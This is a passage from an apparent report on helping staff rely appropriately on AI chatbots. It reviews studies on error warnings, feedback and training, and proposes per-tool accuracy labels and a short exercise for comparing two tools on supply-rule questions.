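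Srinivasan and Thomason reduced these errors by having the AI give reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% across their experiments. But the method depended on users reporting their trust after every question, and the researchers' attempts to infer trust from behavior alone did poorly. The groups of doctors were also small, with about 20 in each condition.

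### When the interface picks the model

These labels depend on the user knowing which tool is answering. Some interfaces choose a model for each question but show one name throughout, which puts their users in much the same position as the students with one voice.

Suppose an interface sends 60 of every 100 travel questions to the invented Tool A, which is right 95% of the time, and 40 to Tool B, which is right 70% of the time. The officer gets 15 wrong answers in 100, just below her break-even rate of one in six, so she accepts everything and spends 450 minutes on rework. If the interface named the tool beside each answer, she could accept Tool A's answers and check Tool B's. She would then spend 90 minutes on rework and 200 on checking, or 290 in all.

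An interface that picks the model should at least show its choice, though there is a reasonable case for hiding it. A good interface might send each question to the model most likely to get it right, and staff would have one record to keep instead of several. The officer could then judge the service as a whole, as people sensibly do with a swarm of drones. But her record would be accurate only while the mix of models stayed the same. If the operator began splitting questions evenly between the models, perhaps to save money, the error rate would rise to 17.5%, which is above her break-even rate, and she could find out only by checking again.

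### Warning people about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI advised them on 60 images and gave wrong advice on 10, all of one kind, with the two colors closely balanced. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

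In the first experiment (175 students), some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. In the second (198 people) and third (243 people), some read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group that never got advice. The table shows the percentage of mistakes on the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

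| Experiment | What participants were told | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20 | 13 |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29 | 19 |
| 2 | General warning | about 17 | about 14 |
| 2 | No warning | about 30 | about 28 |
| 3 | General warning | 32 | 15 |
| 3 | No warning | 35 | 24 |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4 | 6 |

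In the first experiment, "20% wrong" led to reliably fewer mistakes than no information, but only in the second half of the images that came with advice. The equivalent phrasing, "80% correct", did not differ reliably from either, and once the advice stopped, no group differed reliably from another. This modestly supports labels that state the error rate instead of the accuracy. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no clear difference in the third while the AI was giving advice. It did seem to help after the AI was turned off, when people who had read no warning were still repeating its mistakes.

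The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy came closest when asked to guess how often it had been wrong, at 22% against a true figure of 17%. They had also followed its wrong advice most often, so they evidently knew roughly how often it failed but didn't recognize when it did. An overall error rate is thus a weak label for a chatbot, too, and a description of where the tool fails should be more useful.

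Vicente and Matute found no sign that the warnings made people reject correct advice. But most of the other images were so easy that people hardly needed advice, so the warnings could do little harm. On one harder kind of image in the third experiment, correct advice cut mistakes from 13% to 3% among people without a warning and to 5% among those with one, so the warned group kept most of the benefit.

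Other trials found drawbacks. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school seniors a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it. The students then solved math puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time, and they adopted the wrong ones in 52.1% of cases. According to a summary from the University of Warwick, the text did not significantly reduce this, and it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations. Peters and Scharlau tested whether urging people to distrust an AI helps when its advice on classifying shapes gets steadily worse. TRR 318, the German research center where they work, reports that the urging did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

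### Training with answers people can check

Letting people practice looks more promising than giving them a text or an appeal. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop taught pupils aged 13 to 15 to question a chatbot's answers while solving science problems. Among the 116 pupils, those who took the workshop solved more problems, were better at judging which answers were good and asked more follow-up questions. The study measured only short-term effects.

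People probably need to see the right answers during practice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI assistant and then decided whether to change their answers. The assistant argued for the right answer in every early conversation, in half of them or in none. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

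Without feedback, participants could not tell a perfect adviser from one that was always wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that people found hard, and an officer would notice more mistakes in her own field. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which also used hard questions, people agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answers more often than with its right ones (78% versus 67%) when it offered neither sources nor explanations, although the researchers attribute this to their choice of questions. An officer who reads answers without checking them may therefore learn nothing about a tool's reliability, or misjudge it.

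Reliance in these experiments tended to start high and fall only when people saw mistakes, so checking matters most in the first few days with a new tool. But feedback does not guarantee that people will trust each tool separately. People in the gauge experiments often had feedback and still let one aid affect their trust in the others. The assistants that Jones and colleagues compared were as different as possible, whereas the chatbots on GenAI.mil are probably much more alike.

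Training can also describe a tool's weak spots directly. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which weak spots to teach:

coverage = the tool's mistakes of this kind / all of the tool's mistakes

error ratio = wrong answers to questions of this kind / right answers to them

A lesson with high coverage would prevent many mistakes, and one with a high error ratio would rarely put people off good answers. The researchers used a cutoff of 0.5 for the error ratio, or one wrong answer in three. The officer's break-even rate of one wrong answer in six corresponds to an error ratio of 0.2, so she should also learn about weaknesses with ratios between 0.2 and 0.5.

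An earlier team taught people a model's weak spots, but the answers people reached with the model did not become more accurate. Stringham and colleagues found that such lessons did help people predict when a model would fail. Their explanation for the unchanged accuracy is that someone may rightly decide not to trust the model and still be unable to solve the problem alone. That should matter less for travel rules or supply questions, because an officer can look up the answer.

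Almost none of this research involved a second tool. The closest work is Kaur's student thesis, *The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice*, which reports two studies of how experience with ChatGPT affects trust in other AI tools. Its results suggest that experience improves appropriate reliance. But the thesis studied experience rather than training, and people who have used ChatGPT a lot may differ from others in many ways. It is therefore still unknown whether teaching people about one chatbot improves or distorts their use of another.

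### A sample label

A label that fits this evidence would include the number of mistakes, where they occur and what the user should do. The table shows examples for two tools that answer questions about supply rules. Everything in the table is invented except the data rule.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the unit's test | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Usual mistake | Cites an old edition | Leaves out exceptions |
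| Advice | Accept for routine work, and check when a mistake would be costly | Check every answer against the manual |
| Refusals | None in the test | Declines some questions about ammunition |
| Data | Controlled unclassified information allowed here, but not in the public version | Same |
| Tested | 14 September, current model | 14 September, model replaced since |

The label gives a count from the unit's own work because a benchmark score means little to an ordinary user, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. The label should appear beside the answer, with a link to the source, and only for tasks that someone has tested. Telling staff that the tools have little in common would be simpler, but it would be partly false for chatbots, although a similar statement stopped distrust from spreading between state algorithms.

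Nobody has tested this label as a whole. Lopez and colleagues' results suggest that it could change what staff say about the tools without changing which answers they accept, so a trial should count how many right and wrong answers they use.

### A short exercise

Staff could produce the figures for such a label themselves in about an hour, as part of the existing courses on each platform.

1. Choose ten questions from the unit's own work whose answers are in a document at hand.
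2. Put each question to both tools in the same words, and have a colleague remove the tools' names from the answers.
3. Note which answers you would accept as they stand.
4. Look up each question in the document, and mark each answer right or wrong. Record refusals separately.
5. Restore the names, and add up the results by tool and by task.

One of the ten questions might involve a unit that stores batteries in a container that reaches 95°F. Its supply manual, invented for this example, requires an inspection every 90 days, or every 30 days if the storage area gets hotter than 85°F. The officer asks both tools how often the unit must inspect the batteries. Tool A answers "every 30 days" and cites the right paragraph. Tool B cites the same paragraph but answers "every 90 days."

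Both answers look equally well sourced, and she notes that she would accept both. The manual shows that Tool B left out the exception for heat. Under "supply rules," she records one right answer for Tool A and one wrong answer for Tool B, with the note "missed exception." One lookup checks both answers, so checking ten questions at five minutes each takes about 50 minutes. She also learns that the citations weren't enough to show which answer was right.

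Suppose Tool A finishes with nine out of ten on supply rules and Tool B with six out of ten. Luck affects scores from such small samples, so she should adjust both toward the average. With the average accuracy of 80% and standard deviation of ten percentage points assumed earlier, her estimates are 0.84 for Tool A and 0.72 for Tool B. Only Tool A is above the break-even accuracy of 0.833, and the margin is small. She can accept its answers on routine matters but should still check them occasionally.

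Ten questions are enough to show a large difference in accuracy between two tools, but not a small one. If one tool is right 95% of the time and the other 70%, and their mistakes are independent, the weaker tool will match or beat the stronger one in about one exercise out of ten. If they are right 90% and 80% of the time, this will happen in almost four exercises out of ten. If 20 people in a unit each used ten different questions and pooled the results, the chance of this happening with the 90% and 80% tools would fall below 1%.

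### What should carry over

Each score should be tied to the tool and task tested. If Tool A scores nine out of ten on supply rules, that is only weak evidence about its summaries or about Tool B. Refusals should likewise be attributed to the tool, and data rules to the portal.

The habit of checking should carry over from one tool to the next, but it needs to be specific. In some of these trials, general appeals for caution made people reject good advice along with the bad. A better rule would be to check the first ten answers from any new tool on each important task, then decide how often to keep checking based on its score and how serious a mistake would be. For each new tool, the officer can also reuse her questions, the correct answers and her knowledge of where to look things up.

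### When the model changes

The strongest objection to this kind of training is that its lessons go out of date. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school math problems by the skill they required. GPT-3.5-turbo was wrong at least a third of the time on five of the skills, while the later GPT-4o was wrong that often on only one. Users who had learned the older model's weak spots would have avoided using the newer one for several kinds of problem it handled well. An outdated label could likewise be worse than none, because staff would have an official reason to believe it.

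One reason the exercise remains useful when models change is that it teaches a method that can be applied to a new model. Repeating the test also takes less time than running it the first time, because the unit already has the correct answers. With five kinds of task and ten questions for each, looking up the answers would take about four hours once. If comparing an answer with the key takes a minute, retesting three chatbots on all 50 questions would take two and a half hours. In the invented example, an officer lost nearly seven hours over 100 answers by trusting Tool B as if it were Tool A, so one person's retest could quickly save a unit more time than it takes.

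The old scores also provide some evidence about the new model, and mistakes that come from the documents a tool searches may remain after the model changes.

Automation could help with only part of the work. The department could automatically score every new version's answers against a list of correct ones before staff see it. Discovering a model's weak spots automatically is harder, and Stringham and colleagues got mixed results when they tried.

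Staff may not know when a model has changed, which is the harder problem. Retesting every week would waste time, and retesting once a year would leave old scores in use for months. The vendors know the date of each change, so the portal could show it beside the tool's name even before anyone tests the new version.
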